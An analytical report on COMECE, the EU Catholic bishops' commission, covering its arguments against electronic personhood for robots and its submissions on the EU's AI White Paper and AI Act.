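# COMECE, the EU's Catholic bishops' commission, on artificial intelligence and the AI Act

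## What COMECE is and how it speaks to the EU

COMECE, the Commission of the Bishops' Conferences of the European Union, is the body through which the Catholic bishops of the EU's member states deal with the EU institutions. Its Brussels secretariat follows draft laws, answers public consultations and sends speakers to seminars. COMECE has worked on artificial intelligence since 2017, when it argued against giving robots legal personality, which would let them hold legal rights and duties. It has since commented on the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, on autonomous weapons and on the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. In October 2026 its full assembly issued a declaration on AI.

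COMECE is small and has no vote in EU lawmaking. It spent about €1.4 million in 2024, all of it from the member bishops' conferences, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Ethics, health and research, the heading that includes AI, accounted for 4 percent. In 2018 it spent about €1.2 million, with 2 percent under the nearest equivalent heading, according to its *annual report 2018*. One adviser, Friederike Ladenburger, covers ethics, research and health together.

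### Who speaks in COMECE's name

The bishops' conferences delegate bishops to a plenary assembly. It met twice in 2025, near Rome in March and in Brussels in October. The assembly elects a president and four vice-presidents from its members for five years, and can re-elect them once. Jean-Claude Hollerich, the Jesuit archbishop of Luxembourg and later a cardinal, was president from March 2018 to March 2023. Mariano Crociata, an Italian bishop, succeeded him. The secretariat, under its general secretary Manuel Barrios Prieto, reports to the presidency and the assembly.

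COMECE has six commissions of experts, guided by bishops. The Commission on Ethics does most of the work on AI. Its members are legal and scientific experts delegated by the bishops' conferences. Bishop Anton Jamnik presides over it, the Maltese theologian Emmanuel Agius is its moderator, and Ladenburger is its secretary.

How far a COMECE text commits the bishops depends on who issued it, and readers have to infer the ranking from who answers to whom. A declaration by the assembly is the closest thing to a common position of the EU's bishops. The president has the assembly's mandate, but a statement by the president is still one person's wording. Staff write the secretariat's submissions, following a line that the bishops set. Papers from the Commission on Ethics offer expert judgement and have the backing of its presiding bishop, which is less than a vote of the assembly.

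*Robotisation of Life*, COMECE's 2019 reflection on robots, came from a temporary working group of theologians, philosophers, lawyers and engineers under Antonio Autiero, according to *Il-COMECE jippubblika riflessjonijiet fuq ir-robotizzazzjoni tal-ħajja* on the Maltese Church's website, Knisja.mt. In *A European Call for Responsibility*, Jamnik (2024) proposed discussing an international moratorium on some research into self-conscious machines. He signed the text as president of the Commission on Ethics, so the proposal should not be reported as a demand of all the EU's bishops.

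The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has a diplomat in Brussels, the apostolic nuncio to the EU. Pope Francis appointed Archbishop Bernardito Auza to the post in March 2025. The nuncio represents the Holy See to the EU as an ambassador would, while COMECE represents the local churches inside the Union. In an interview with COMECE, Auza called the commission "the Church's logical response to the creation of the European Union" and said the two offices act at "different yet intersecting levels". COMECE always invites the nuncio to its assembly, and Auza's predecessor, Noël Treanor, had once been COMECE's general secretary.

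Both offices draw on Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of teaching on society. Four principles recur in it:

- **Human dignity:** every person has a worth that does not depend on ability, usefulness or social standing.
- **The common good:** society should secure the conditions in which all its members and groups can flourish.
- **Solidarity:** people are responsible for one another, and above all for the weakest.
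- **Subsidiarity:** a decision belongs at the lowest level able to take it well.

Subsidiarity is also a principle of EU law, so on that point at least bishops and officials share a vocabulary.

### Article 17 and the AI Act

COMECE's formal route to the EU institutions is Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which the Treaty of Lisbon brought into EU law in 2009. Its first paragraph protects the status that churches have under national law, and its second does the same for philosophical and non-confessional organisations, such as humanist associations. The third requires the EU to maintain an "open, transparent and regular dialogue with these churches and organisations", as quoted in *Religion and Human Rights* by the Jesuit European Social Centre (JESC). The article does not require the institutions to act on what they hear.

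As part of this dialogue, the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds a high-level meeting with religious leaders every year, and the European Parliament runs seminars on particular policies. COMECE also has working meetings with the Commission's dialogue coordinator. It visits the government that holds the rotating presidency of the EU Council, usually together with the Conference of European Churches, which represents Orthodox, Protestant and Anglican churches. Outside Article 17, COMECE can answer public consultations like anyone else.

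Insiders have doubts about how well this works. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible for the dialogue, agreed with the bishops in October 2025 that the high-level meetings risked becoming a formality. Stefan Lunte, who retired that December after thirty years as an adviser at the secretariat, told COMECE that the relationship had entered "a phase of routine", like that of an old couple. He listed COMECE's tools in the 1990s as meals first and letters second.

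The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and invited public comment. In its response, COMECE complained that the paper had left out the churches. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and Council adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force that August.

### Eight years of dialogue on AI

The Article 17 meetings on AI began earlier, while a High-Level Expert Group was preparing ethics guidelines for the Commission. On 10 September 2018, officials met several religious organisations. According to the European Commission's minutes, *Meeting on the Commission's approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), COMECE and the Protestant Church in Germany asked for a broad public debate on the guidelines. COMECE also reported trouble registering as a religious organisation with the European AI Alliance, the online forum the Commission wanted to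 use for that debate. Officials acknowledged the problem and promised that the forum's administrators would deal with it.

At a second meeting, on 9 January 2019, religious and humanist bodies discussed the draft guidelines. COMECE appears only briefly in the minutes, the European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its representative asked what role the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the Commission's advisory body on ethics, had played in the draft, and mentioned the G20 as a forum for international work.

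The Parliament's seminar of 19 March 2019, "Artificial Intelligence: Ethical Concerns", was larger. The programme, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), lists eight speakers from faith and philosophical bodies alongside MEPs and academics. Dominique Lambert, a professor of philosophy and physics at Namur who also coordinated COMECE's working group on armed drones, spoke for COMECE. Mady Delvaux, one of the seminar's two rapporteurs, was the MEP behind the Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, which had suggested the status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots.

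Lambert asked what vision of human flourishing should guide the technology and warned that "technical capacity has gone beyond our ethical capacity" to reflect on it (quoted in the Baha'i International Community's *EU seeks guidance from religious and non-confessional organizations about ethical concerns*, 2019). JESC's *Artificial Intelligence and ethical concerns* (2019), a participant's account, describes debates about lost factory jobs, election hacking and who pays when a robot does harm. Neither account mentions a decision or a follow-up.

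Three weeks later the Commission published the finished guidelines. COMECE's *EU Guidelines promote a Human-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2019) welcomed the weight they gave to human autonomy and human oversight, and their treatment of lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack human targets without human control) as a critical concern. COMECE wrote that these points reflected some of its recommendations. It had sent a written contribution to the expert group in February.

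This is the closest thing to a recorded result from the whole period, but it is weak evidence of influence. The churches had received the draft shortly before Christmas, and the Conference of European Churches (2019) had already discussed its sections on autonomous weapons and human autonomy in comments sent on 1 February. COMECE may have helped to keep those passages in, but it did not add them.

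Hollerich was president throughout these exchanges. His foreword to the annual report 2018 names "technological development and digitalisation" first in a list of challenges that also includes global warming, demography and migration. He wrote that all of them call for a constructive spirit, solidarity and attention to creation and the common good, and that the Church's dialogue with the EU should not be reduced to "mere formal encounters". In November 2018 COMECE presented a paper, *Shaping the future of work*, with 17 policy recommendations on the digital and ecological transitions. Bordoni, in *EU bishops urge policy-makers to shape labour policies according to common good*, lists Hollerich among the speakers at the launch but does not quote him. Neither the foreword nor Bordoni's article contains a statement by him about AI specifically.

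The European Parliament held an Article 17 roundtable on 15 November 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act. Its poster for the event, *Artificial intelligence and fundamental human values* (2023), lists Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the two MEPs steering the law through Parliament, among the speakers. The roundtable gave Article 17 partners a chance to meet them.

COMECE has since organised its own events, including a conference on AI and human trafficking at the Parliament on 30 September 2025. It held the conference with the Santa Marta Group, an alliance of Catholic bishops and police chiefs, and the Spanish MEP Javier Zarzalejos hosted it. Barrios Prieto and the migration adviser José Luis Bazán spoke for COMECE. Officials from the UN's crime office, the EU's anti-trafficking office and the Commission department in charge of AI policy also spoke.

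According to COMECE's *Artificial Intelligence and the fight against human trafficking* (2025), conference participants discussed how traffickers use social media algorithms, deepfakes and virtual currencies to recruit victims and profit from them, and how AI can help the police spot patterns and find victims. Panellists pointed out that EU privacy law sets clear limits on such police use. In *Welcome at AI and Human Trafficking conference*, Kenney, the Santa Marta Group's bishop, said that trafficking has up to 50 million victims and makes $235 billion a year in criminal profits, while governments spend less than $1 billion fighting it. The conference seems to have produced no joint text, but Kenney took the subject to COMECE's assembly, which opened the next day and discussed with him how to strengthen action at EU level.

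COMECE held an "Ethics of AI" dialogue in Brussels, probably in February 2026, with European Future Talks, a series of consultations that Christian Gsodam of the EU's diplomatic service founded to bring churches into debates on EU policy. Camara's *Will AI marginalize the faithful?* places the dialogue "earlier this month" and mentions the previous week's AI summit in New Delhi, which dates the article to February 2026. But COMECE lists a workshop called "The Ethics of AI" at Caritas Europa in Brussels on 11 December 2025, and Dublin City University's *Centre for Religion, Human Values, and International Relations* had announced a Brussels meeting for 2025 to share the results of the Future Talks. The dialogue and the workshop may be the same event. February 2026 is the better date for the dialogue because only Camara's article names both organisers.

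The series had already dealt with AI in Dublin in April 2024, at a meeting of more than 60 people from churches, government, universities and business. Dublin City University's *Meeting on the Ethics of AI* (2024) gives the meeting's conclusions, which called for caution in deploying AI and for "substantive regulation" because voluntary commitments to general principles would not be enough. In Brussels, the discussion turned to how officials would apply the new law. Ladenburger told Camara that dialogue mattered all the more because the Commission had given no clear guidance on high-risk AI, which the Act allows only under set legal requirements. The Commission had just missed its February deadline for that guidance. Camara reports warnings from the dialogue but no agreed text.

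On 9 June 2026 Agius spoke for COMECE at a Parliament seminar on health and well-being in the age of AI, which Vice-President Antonella Sberna hosted under Article 17. His panel dealt with the regulation of digital environments. COMECE's *Artificial Intelligence must serve the human person* (2026) summarises the speech, which drew on *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May encyclical on AI. Agius argued that digital environments should strengthen human relationships, not replace them. He also said that technical regulation alone is not enough, because good governance of AI needs a robust understanding of human dignity and a commitment to the common good.

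It is hard to see how an official could have acted on this. Thomas Ploug, a Danish professor of AI ethics, was more specific at a European Commission seminar, which the Conference of European Churches reported on the same day in *CEC contributes to EU dialogue on ethical and social impact* (2026). He asked for "actionable rights" that would let individuals protect themselves and influence where AI is used. COMECE's account of the Parliament seminar mentions no commitment from the institutions.

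### Two complaints about access

Secularists object that Article 17 gives churches a privilege. Churches can answer consultations and ask for meetings as any association can, and Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union already promises civil society an "open, transparent and regular dialogue". Secularists argue that repeating this promise specifically for churches gives special access to organisations whose leaders citizens did not elect.

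The usual reply is that Article 17 also covers non-confessional bodies, and the record on AI supports this. The European Commission's *High-Level Meeting with philosophical and non-confessional organisations* (2018) records that twelve such organisations discussed AI with Vice-President Andrus Ansip in June 2018, almost three months before the churches had their own discussion. The invitation to the June 2026 seminar, COMECE's *European Parliament to host Article 17 Dialogue Seminar* (2026), also includes them.

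Two of the eight faith and philosophical speakers on the European Parliament's programme in March 2019 were humanists. The Catholic Church alone had as many, Lambert for COMECE and Bishop Paul Tighe for the Holy See. Equal treatment of humanists also does not answer the more basic objection that no group should get a channel that a consumer group lacks because of its worldview.

Church-linked speakers make nearly the opposite complaint. Ladenburger told Camara that faith groups risk being marginalised when "technical, commercial, and regulatory actors" shape the guidance on the AI Act. Philip McDonagh, who directs the Dublin centre, added that faith groups reach an estimated 84 percent of the world's population and have too little representation. COMECE had a similar grievance earlier over the AI Alliance, and the Conference of European Churches protested in 2019 that a draft delivered just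 before Christmas had left no time to consult its members before the January meeting.

Still, "shut out" is too strong for the record as a whole. Agius sat on the Commission's ethics advisory group in 2018, the year it issued its statement on AI. The complaint is more convincing about the present stage. Article 17 gets a church into seminars on the ethics of AI, but officials and technical specialists work out elsewhere what a hospital or an employer must do to comply, and a church can have very little access to those discussions. COMECE has been trying to join them. It contributes to the EU's Apply AI Alliance, a consultation body, and reports that it has applied for a place on the AI Act's Advisory Forum.

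## Why COMECE refuses to treat machines as persons

COMECE began its work on AI by objecting to the idea of giving robots legal status as "electronic persons". In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, MEPs asked the European Commission to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. Paragraph 59 listed six options for the Commission to study. Most concerned insurance and compensation funds, with a public register to link each robot to its fund. The last, paragraph 59(f), was to create a special legal status "in the long run", making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

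The MEPs feared that the usual rules might not identify anyone who has to pay when a robot learns from its own experience and does something that its manufacturer, owner and user could not have foreseen. They did not claim that robots were free or conscious. They described a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", and in paragraph 56 they placed responsibility, "at least at the present stage", with a human and not a robot.

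COMECE's secretariat objected in two submissions. One went to Parliament's legal affairs committee and, according to COMECE's summary, also covered privacy, data protection and poverty. The other, COMECE's *Public Consultation on the rules on liability of the producer* (2017), answered a Commission questionnaire about defective products and argued against paragraph 59(f) in the box for other comments. It warned that a robot with legal personality might acquire rights and duties beyond liability, under contract law, copyright law and even family law. It also saw no solid scientific basis for Parliament's references to robots' "unpredictable behaviour".

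For its legal arguments, the secretariat relied on *European civil law rules in robotics*, a 2016 study by Professor Nevejans from the European Parliament's research service. Nevejans concluded that creating an electronic person would be "inappropriate and out-of-place", so Parliament had advice against the idea before it voted.

### Robots as creatures of their makers

Two years later, COMECE's *Robotisation of Life* (2019) turned these objections into an ethical argument. It defines a robot as usually having a sensor that gathers information from its surroundings, a processor that works on that information, and an effector that acts on the surroundings. This definition leaves out learning from experience, which Parliament had listed as an optional characteristic of a smart robot. The omission matters because COMECE's argument depends on the idea that robots only follow their programming.

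COMECE writes in the paper that nobody should demonise or reject technological advances, and it lists benefits such as safer workplaces, more precise surgery and prostheses. But it worries about the motives behind robotics, which it thinks has developed in a culture that no longer tolerates human limits, including ageing and physical weakness. It wants societies to treat robots as an opportunity, never as an absolute necessity.

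COMECE then describes a paradox. To gain more control over their surroundings, people have to give power to machines, which limits their own part in what happens. For example, a hospital with machines that administer treatments automatically, one of the medical uses COMECE mentions, can probably treat more patients, but its staff make fewer of the decisions. A manager who delegates to an employee also gives up some control, but the employee can answer for the work, and COMECE denies that a machine can.

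COMECE starts from "creaturality", the condition of being made by another. God created human beings, and human beings design and program robots. Both humans and robots can start processes, interact with others, and do things that are good or evil in the sense of harmless or harmful. But a robot acts only according to its original programming, so it is "not properly a moral agent". The most important point, according to COMECE, is that a human being can question the criteria and principles behind a decision, as Adam did in the Garden of Eden, while a robot can only follow its procedures.

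This second point separates people from robots. COMECE holds that people also have a maker and are still free, so having a maker cannot be the difference.

COMECE says the robot is incapable of critical reflection "at least in its present phase of development". The claim is therefore partly a factual one about current machines, and it may not hold for later ones. COMECE took a position without such a qualification in its contribution to a consultation on digital ethics by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, where it held that robots should "always remain objects under the responsibility of human persons".

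### From freedom to responsibility

COMECE does not set out its central argument formally. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Only a being with a capacity for freedom can exercise responsibility.
2. Freedom is more than autonomy. It includes the ability to question the criteria on which one acts.
3. A machine acts only on its programming and cannot question its criteria.
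4. Therefore a machine cannot be responsible, however autonomous it is, and responsibility for what it does stays with humans.

The second premise is plausible, but Parliament had not denied it. The MEPs used "autonomy" to mean the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, and a machine could have that without being free in COMECE's sense. The two disagree about the first premise. COMECE treats legal liability as a form of moral responsibility, which only free beings can have, while Parliament was looking for a way to compensate victims.

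The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. Even if a machine cannot be responsible, it does not follow that some human is, since perhaps nobody is. Agius comes close to admitting this in *New Challenges and Opportunities for Catholic Theological Reflection*. He asks whether robots, designers, engineers and programmers could share responsibility, and replies that none of them would then be the ultimate source of the action, which dilutes the notion of responsibility altogether.

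Strict liability lets the law deal with this problem without solving it, because a producer has to compensate the victim whether or not the producer was at fault. In 2017, COMECE had pointed to the EU's strict rules on defective products. But under such rules a human or a company pays because legislators decided so, and the argument about freedom does little to justify that liability.

### "Autonomy" and "behaviour"

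COMECE later extended the argument to vocabulary. Its *Annex to the public consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cautioned against using words like "autonomy" and "behaviour" for AI, because they are typical of a human person and entail reason, choice and freedom. The advice supported COMECE's case against separate liability rules for different levels of autonomous functioning, which it thought would lead to disputes over how to classify each case.

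Galassini (2021), in *Religious or Belief Actors and the European Commission's White Paper*, compared the responses of eleven religious and philosophical organisations. She traces COMECE's advice to its view that AI systems are not moral agents on a par with human beings, so the moral criteria for human acts do not apply to them. Agius similarly argues that equating robotic agency with human agency is a "category mistake", the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating a thing as if it belonged to a kind it does not.

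This advice has some merit, since calling a product autonomous makes it easier to forget which company built and sold it. But it fits badly with the 2019 paper. "Freedom is more than autonomy" is a useful reply only if a machine could have autonomy without freedom, and in 2020 COMECE counted freedom as part of what autonomy means. The advice on "behaviour" is harder to defend, because engineers talk about the behaviour of bridges and gases without supposing that they choose anything.

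### Companies, robots and animals

COMECE argues on legal grounds that a company may be a person in law but a robot may not. It says that human beings have legal personality simply by being human, while a company has it through a legal fiction that presupposes people acting behind it. In 2017 the secretariat added that a company exists only because of an initial expression of human will. Parliament had justified electronic personality on nearly the opposite ground, the robot's supposed independence from people.

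COMECE also appeals to Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. This argument is weaker, because the article guarantees legal personality to every human being without reserving it for humans. Companies have long had legal personality, and this does not violate anyone's rights under Article 6.

Some lawyers had suggested a more modest solution, modelling liability for robots on liability for animals. COMECE rejects this too, calling it a "perilous shift" towards regarding robots as living things. That seems an overreaction, since rules on animals generally make the owner or keeper pay without treating the animal as a legal person. Alongside product liability, COMECE prefers the rules on damage caused by things in a person's care. These would often lead to the same defendant, so COMECE's objection is mostly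 to the symbolism of the animal model.

The rest of the 2019 paper, on work and social justice, depends little on personhood. COMECE expects robots to create new kinds of jobs and to spare people dangerous work. It also expects them to take over the simple tasks that young people and unskilled workers have traditionally done, which would make those groups' jobs less secure and polarise the labour market. It asks legislators to protect workers' rights and the common good, and it warns that robotics can widen existing inequalities within societies and between societies that can afford the technology and those that cannot. The paper contains no estimates of how many jobs are at stake and no specific policy for sharing the gains.

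COMECE got the result it wanted on legal personality. The Commission's expert group on AI opposed granting it to AI systems, as COMECE's *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges* noted, citing COMECE's own 2017 submission. In June 2020 COMECE welcomed the fact that the idea had been "definitely discarded". That October Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, and stated in its annex that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". It is hard to credit COMECE with much of this. Agius himself writes that the electronic-person proposal met wide criticism, and the signatories of an open letter had also objected to the European Parliament's paragraph 59(f).

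### Does the argument hold up?

*Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, an article from VUB, a Brussels university, argues that Parliament "got it wrong" when it changed its mind, and that its new framework amounts to "ad hoc patches" on existing law. A defender of limited personality can also use COMECE's account of companies to argue that if a company may be a person because people stand behind it, a robot could be one too, since people could also stand behind a robot. Parliament's 2017 list included a way to arrange this, with a fund for each category of robot and a register naming everyone who pays into it.

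The best reply, from the Nevejans study, is that companies can act in law "solely because there is a human being behind the scenes", whereas a robot is just a tool. If there are identifiable people behind the robot, a victim can claim from them directly, and making the robot a legal person adds little. It could also do harm, because a manufacturer might put too little money into the robot's fund and leave the victim with a defendant that cannot pay. Parliament's draft of the 2020 resolution made a similar argument. In the text that appears in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*, legal personality is unnecessary because harm from AI is always the result of "someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems".

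This is a good argument that electronic personhood would be useless or risky, but COMECE makes the stronger claim that such a status contradicts the concept of responsibility. The example of companies counts against that claim. A company has no freedom of its own, yet courts regularly order companies to pay damages. If the freedom of a company's directors and shareholders is enough for it to be held responsible, it is unclear why the freedom of a robot's registered backers would not be.

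A more serious problem is the premise about programming, because "original programming" poorly describes how a trained model comes to act as it does. Developers choose the data, the design and the training method rather than writing the model's responses line by line. Training then sets the model's parameters, often with results that the developers did not predict. Parliament had already raised this in 2017, when it distinguished skills a robot gains from training from those it learns on its own. COMECE's doubts about unpredictable behaviour look less convincing now than they did then.

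Agius accepts that a robot's agency comes partly from the learning processes it has gone through, but argues that it still lacks intentionality, by which he means that its goals are not its own. They are built into its algorithms, so moral judgement applies to the designers and programmers. This gives COMECE a better premise than the one in the 2019 paper, since it does not require anybody to have written or foreseen each action, but it is harder to prove. Human goals also have sources outside the person, in biology and upbringing, and Agius needs to explain why these origins leave room for freedom while a machine's do not. He answers that only humans are created in the image of God, so readers who do not share that belief will need another reason.

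For liability, though, COMECE may not need to win this point. A producer is strictly liable whether the fault lies in the code or in something the system learned. The practical difficulty is that a victim has to prove the product was defective. By 2020, COMECE was asking for changes to the liability rules.

The third challenge comes from the Protestant Church in Germany (EKD). In its response to the White Paper, the EKD thought existing product liability law was sufficient for now. But Galassini reports that it supported amending existing legislation once autonomous systems are fully on the market. It thought such systems would need to be subject to legal entities such as "electronic assistants", which could guarantee that the systems meet ethical standards.

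The EKD's position looks like a Christian endorsement of something COMECE considers incoherent, so COMECE's view should not be presented as the only one open to churches. But the two positions may be closer than they seem. In Galassini's wording, the AI system is subject to the legal entity, which suggests that the entity is a supervisor or guarantor more than a machine with rights. If people run the electronic assistant, it resembles a company, and COMECE has no objection in principle. If the assistant is itself a machine, all of COMECE's objections apply. Galassini summarises the EKD's position in a single footnote and does not say which the EKD had in mind. The clear difference is that the EKD expected autonomous systems to require new legal forms eventually, while COMECE expected the existing ones to be enough.

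### The 2024 text on self-conscious machines

The text that Jamnik signed for the Commission on Ethics on 27 January 2024 quotes the 2019 passage on legal personality and applies it to a new question, whether copyright should protect a purely artificial system. Most of the text concerns the AI Act. Its final paragraphs go well beyond the 2019 paper. They state that generative AI, large language models and continued research into self-conscious systems have turned "a speculative notion into a tangible possibility" and drawn attention to existential risks. The text then proposes discussing an international moratorium on some of this research.

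COMECE released a statement under the same title on 2 February, but it is unclear whether that version still contained the passage proposing a moratorium. The press release (COMECE, 2024) mentions neither existential risk nor a moratorium. It does report support for Pope Francis's call for a binding international treaty on AI, which is not in the January text, so the commission may have revised the ending in the intervening week. AgenSIR (2024), an Italian Catholic news agency, also highlighted the treaty and the opposition to legal personality. Press releases leave out a great deal, so the omission does not prove that COMECE cut the passage, but it is safer to attribute the moratorium proposal to the text of 27 January.

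The proposal is hard to reconcile with the 2019 premise. If machines only carry out their programming, there is little reason to expect a self-conscious one, let alone to consider banning the research. The January text contains the same tension. A page before the proposal, it lists self-consciousness among the human capacities distinct from the activities of "intelligent machines" and warns against anthropomorphising AI.

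The 2019 qualification offers the easiest way to reconcile them. If robots lack critical reflection only "in their present phase", a later machine might have it, and a moratorium would be a precaution against building something that does not fit COMECE's categories. COMECE could also hold that a self-conscious machine would still not be free, or would still lack the dignity of a human person. But then it would have to explain what the moratorium is for. It might be meant to protect people from the machine, or to avoid creating a being that can suffer, and the January text does not specify which.

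The text also does not explain why existential risk should depend on self-consciousness. In the paradox described in the 2019 paper, people lose control to machines with no inner life simply because they keep delegating decisions to them. A moratorium limited to research on self-conscious machines would not address that risk.

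## What COMECE asked of AI law, and what the EU enacted

Electronic personhood was off the agenda by 2020, so COMECE could turn to which AI systems the law should regulate and how strictly. Its most detailed answer is the submission that Ladenburger sent to the European Commission on 13 June 2020, the day before the White Paper consultation closed. The submission consists of a questionnaire, in which most comment boxes were limited to 500 characters, and a longer annex. COMECE accepted the Commission's basic plan to set binding requirements for high-risk AI and rely on existing law and voluntary labels for the rest. It disagreed mainly about how to decide which AI is high-risk.

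### Which uses are high-risk

Under the White Paper's test, a system counted as high-risk only if it met two conditions. It had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the way people used it also had to make significant risks likely. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment software, which meets only the first condition because a fault in it will not normally do serious harm.

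COMECE was "not convinced that a sector in itself should be seen as more high-risk". It proposed ignoring the sector and examining how people use each application. Each application would fall into one of four levels, according to whether its potential for harm was "some", "regular or significant", "serious" or "untenable". The consequences would range from a pre-sale approval procedure to a partial ban.

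COMECE borrowed this scale from the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the German government. The German version has five levels. COMECE dropped the lowest, for applications with little or no potential for harm, and most of the detail about what should happen at each level. In the German scheme, systems with "some" potential for harm face fairly light duties, such as publishing a risk assessment, and approval in advance is required only from the next level up. COMECE's summary includes nothing milder than approval, probably because the response box allowed only 500 characters. On a literal reading, even slightly risky software would need approval, which does not fit with COMECE's wish to limit binding rules to high-risk AI.

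The claim that individual assessment would "ensure full legal certainty" is harder to defend. A company can look up a list of regulated uses before it builds anything, but it cannot be sure how an assessor will judge its product. COMECE itself had raised this problem when it opposed separate liability rules for different levels of autonomy. The advantage of individual assessment is that it can catch dangerous uses legislators did not foresee.

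### A voter-influencing system under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells political campaigns an AI system that profiles individual voters and writes each of them messages meant to change their vote.

This system would probably have fallen outside the new requirements under the White Paper's test. The Commission's examples of risky sectors did not include political campaigning, and a private consultancy is not part of the public sector. The White Paper also allowed some uses to count as high-risk in any sector, but its examples were recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces).

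Under COMECE's proposal, the sector in which an AI system is used would not matter. When asked in the questionnaire which uses were most concerning, COMECE put "AI applications influencing democratic processes" first, ahead of AI in the administration of justice, border patrols by unmanned robots, and care robots. It did not assign any of these uses to a level. If assessors judged a system's potential for harm to be serious, the company would presumably need approval before selling it, and a partial ban might rule out some of its functions.

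Article 6 of the final AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second covers uses listed in Annex III. Point 8(b) of that annex includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or the way people vote, but not tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. Providers of listed systems can sometimes argue that their product poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles individuals.

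The company therefore has to manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. But it can assess its own compliance, and no authority has to approve the system first. Article 5 bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, so an extreme version of the system could be illegal.

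COMECE got the classification it wanted here, but through a list and with a weaker check than it had proposed. The Commission's 2021 draft did not include the category, and Parliament added it during the negotiations.

### Children, care homes and church finances

Much of the 2020 submission is about particular groups of people. COMECE called children the most vulnerable of those affected by AI and asked for "strong clauses" to protect them, perhaps modelled on the EU's rules for audiovisual media. It also wanted legislators to consult parents and family associations.

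COMECE asked that the use of care robots in nursing homes be "visible, predictable and terminable" for each person under a robot's supervision, and that the law reduce the danger of deception. However, a resident with dementia may not be able to decide whether to end a robot's use. COMECE saw a similar difficulty with personal data, and suggested clarifying that people can use a living will, made while they are still able to consent, to give instructions about the future processing of their data.

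COMECE saw little reason to apply the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, more flexibly to AI. It asked for close monitoring of the article that restricts fully automated decisions about people. It pointed out that profiling by religion can harm believers in both majority and minority groups. For face recognition, it wanted strict application of the GDPR and more EU guidance, but not a ban.

Some of COMECE's requests were about the Church's own position. It supported using AI against money laundering but warned against a "society of control" and against "undue interference in the organisation of Churches and charitable organisations". A charity that sends money abroad has good reason to worry about automated checks, but investigators cannot simply exempt churches, and COMECE did not explain where undue interference begins.

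It also repeated its doubts from 2017 about creating an EU agency for AI, because it thought the existing bodies were sufficient. If the EU did create a coordinating body, COMECE wanted churches to be explicitly included among the stakeholders, as partners under Article 17. COMECE's press summary, *A sustained ethical discourse has to accompany discussions on regulating AI* (2020), gives a paragraph each to the agency and the place of churches but includes children only as one word in a list of topics.

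### COMECE among the religious and belief groups

In Galassini's comparison, COMECE was one of only three of the eleven religious or belief respondents that wanted to limit new binding requirements to high-risk AI. The other two were the European Masonic Institute, which represents a French women's Masonic lodge, and Sustensis, a British think tank concerned with superintelligence. Five respondents wanted a wider scope, including the Protestant EKD and the German Caritas Association, a Catholic welfare body.

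COMECE's support for a graded scale was much less distinctive. Galassini found that the EKD, the Conference of European Churches and the German Catholic bishops' office in Berlin also supported one.

The respondents disagreed most about biometric identification in public places. The German bishops' office thought existing law was enough. COMECE and German Caritas would accept the technology only in certain cases or under certain conditions. COMECE required its use to be necessary, proportionate and tied to a specific purpose. The EKD wanted no use until the EU had passed specific rules. Bread for the World, the development agency of Germany's Protestant churches, wanted a permanent ban because it expected mass surveillance that would fall most heavily on migrants and other groups the police already watch closely.

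COMECE and Bread for the World both appealed to fundamental rights, but COMECE's position depends on authorities respecting the conditions once the cameras are in place. Bread for the World did not think the risk was worth taking, and COMECE's short answer does not really address that fear.

In May 2023 Parliament's committees voted 58 to 10, with 36 abstentions, to keep a ban on biometric identification, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. The final Act is less strict. It bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, except to find victims and missing people, to prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and to locate suspects in serious crimes. This rule is closer to COMECE's answer than to Bread for the World's, but more specific than anything COMECE proposed.

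### COMECE's input during the negotiations

COMECE continued to follow the law after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. COMECE's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) describes four suggestions it made while Parliament and Council were negotiating:

- The law should also cover private users, not only people using AI in their work.
- Legislators should deal with the danger that the list of high-risk systems is exhaustive, which would leave unlisted systems without significant restrictions.
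- The strictest rules should apply to AI decisions about life and death.
- Independent third parties should assess AI systems before they go on the market.

COMECE made the second suggestion because it was concerned about dangerous systems missing from the list, which was also why it had preferred individual assessment. The suggestion therefore need not be a change of mind, though in 2020 COMECE had wanted binding rules only for high-risk AI.

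COMECE's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists "Voting Advice" on the AI Act dated 1 June 2023. The European Parliament voted on its negotiating position on 14 June, according to that day's minutes, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The annual report does not include the content of the advice, but it describes COMECE's contribution in the final phase as stressing ethical evaluation, citizens' fundamental rights and the principle that only humans are free and accountable. Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, spoke to COMECE's Commission on Ethics that year.

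### The February 2024 statement

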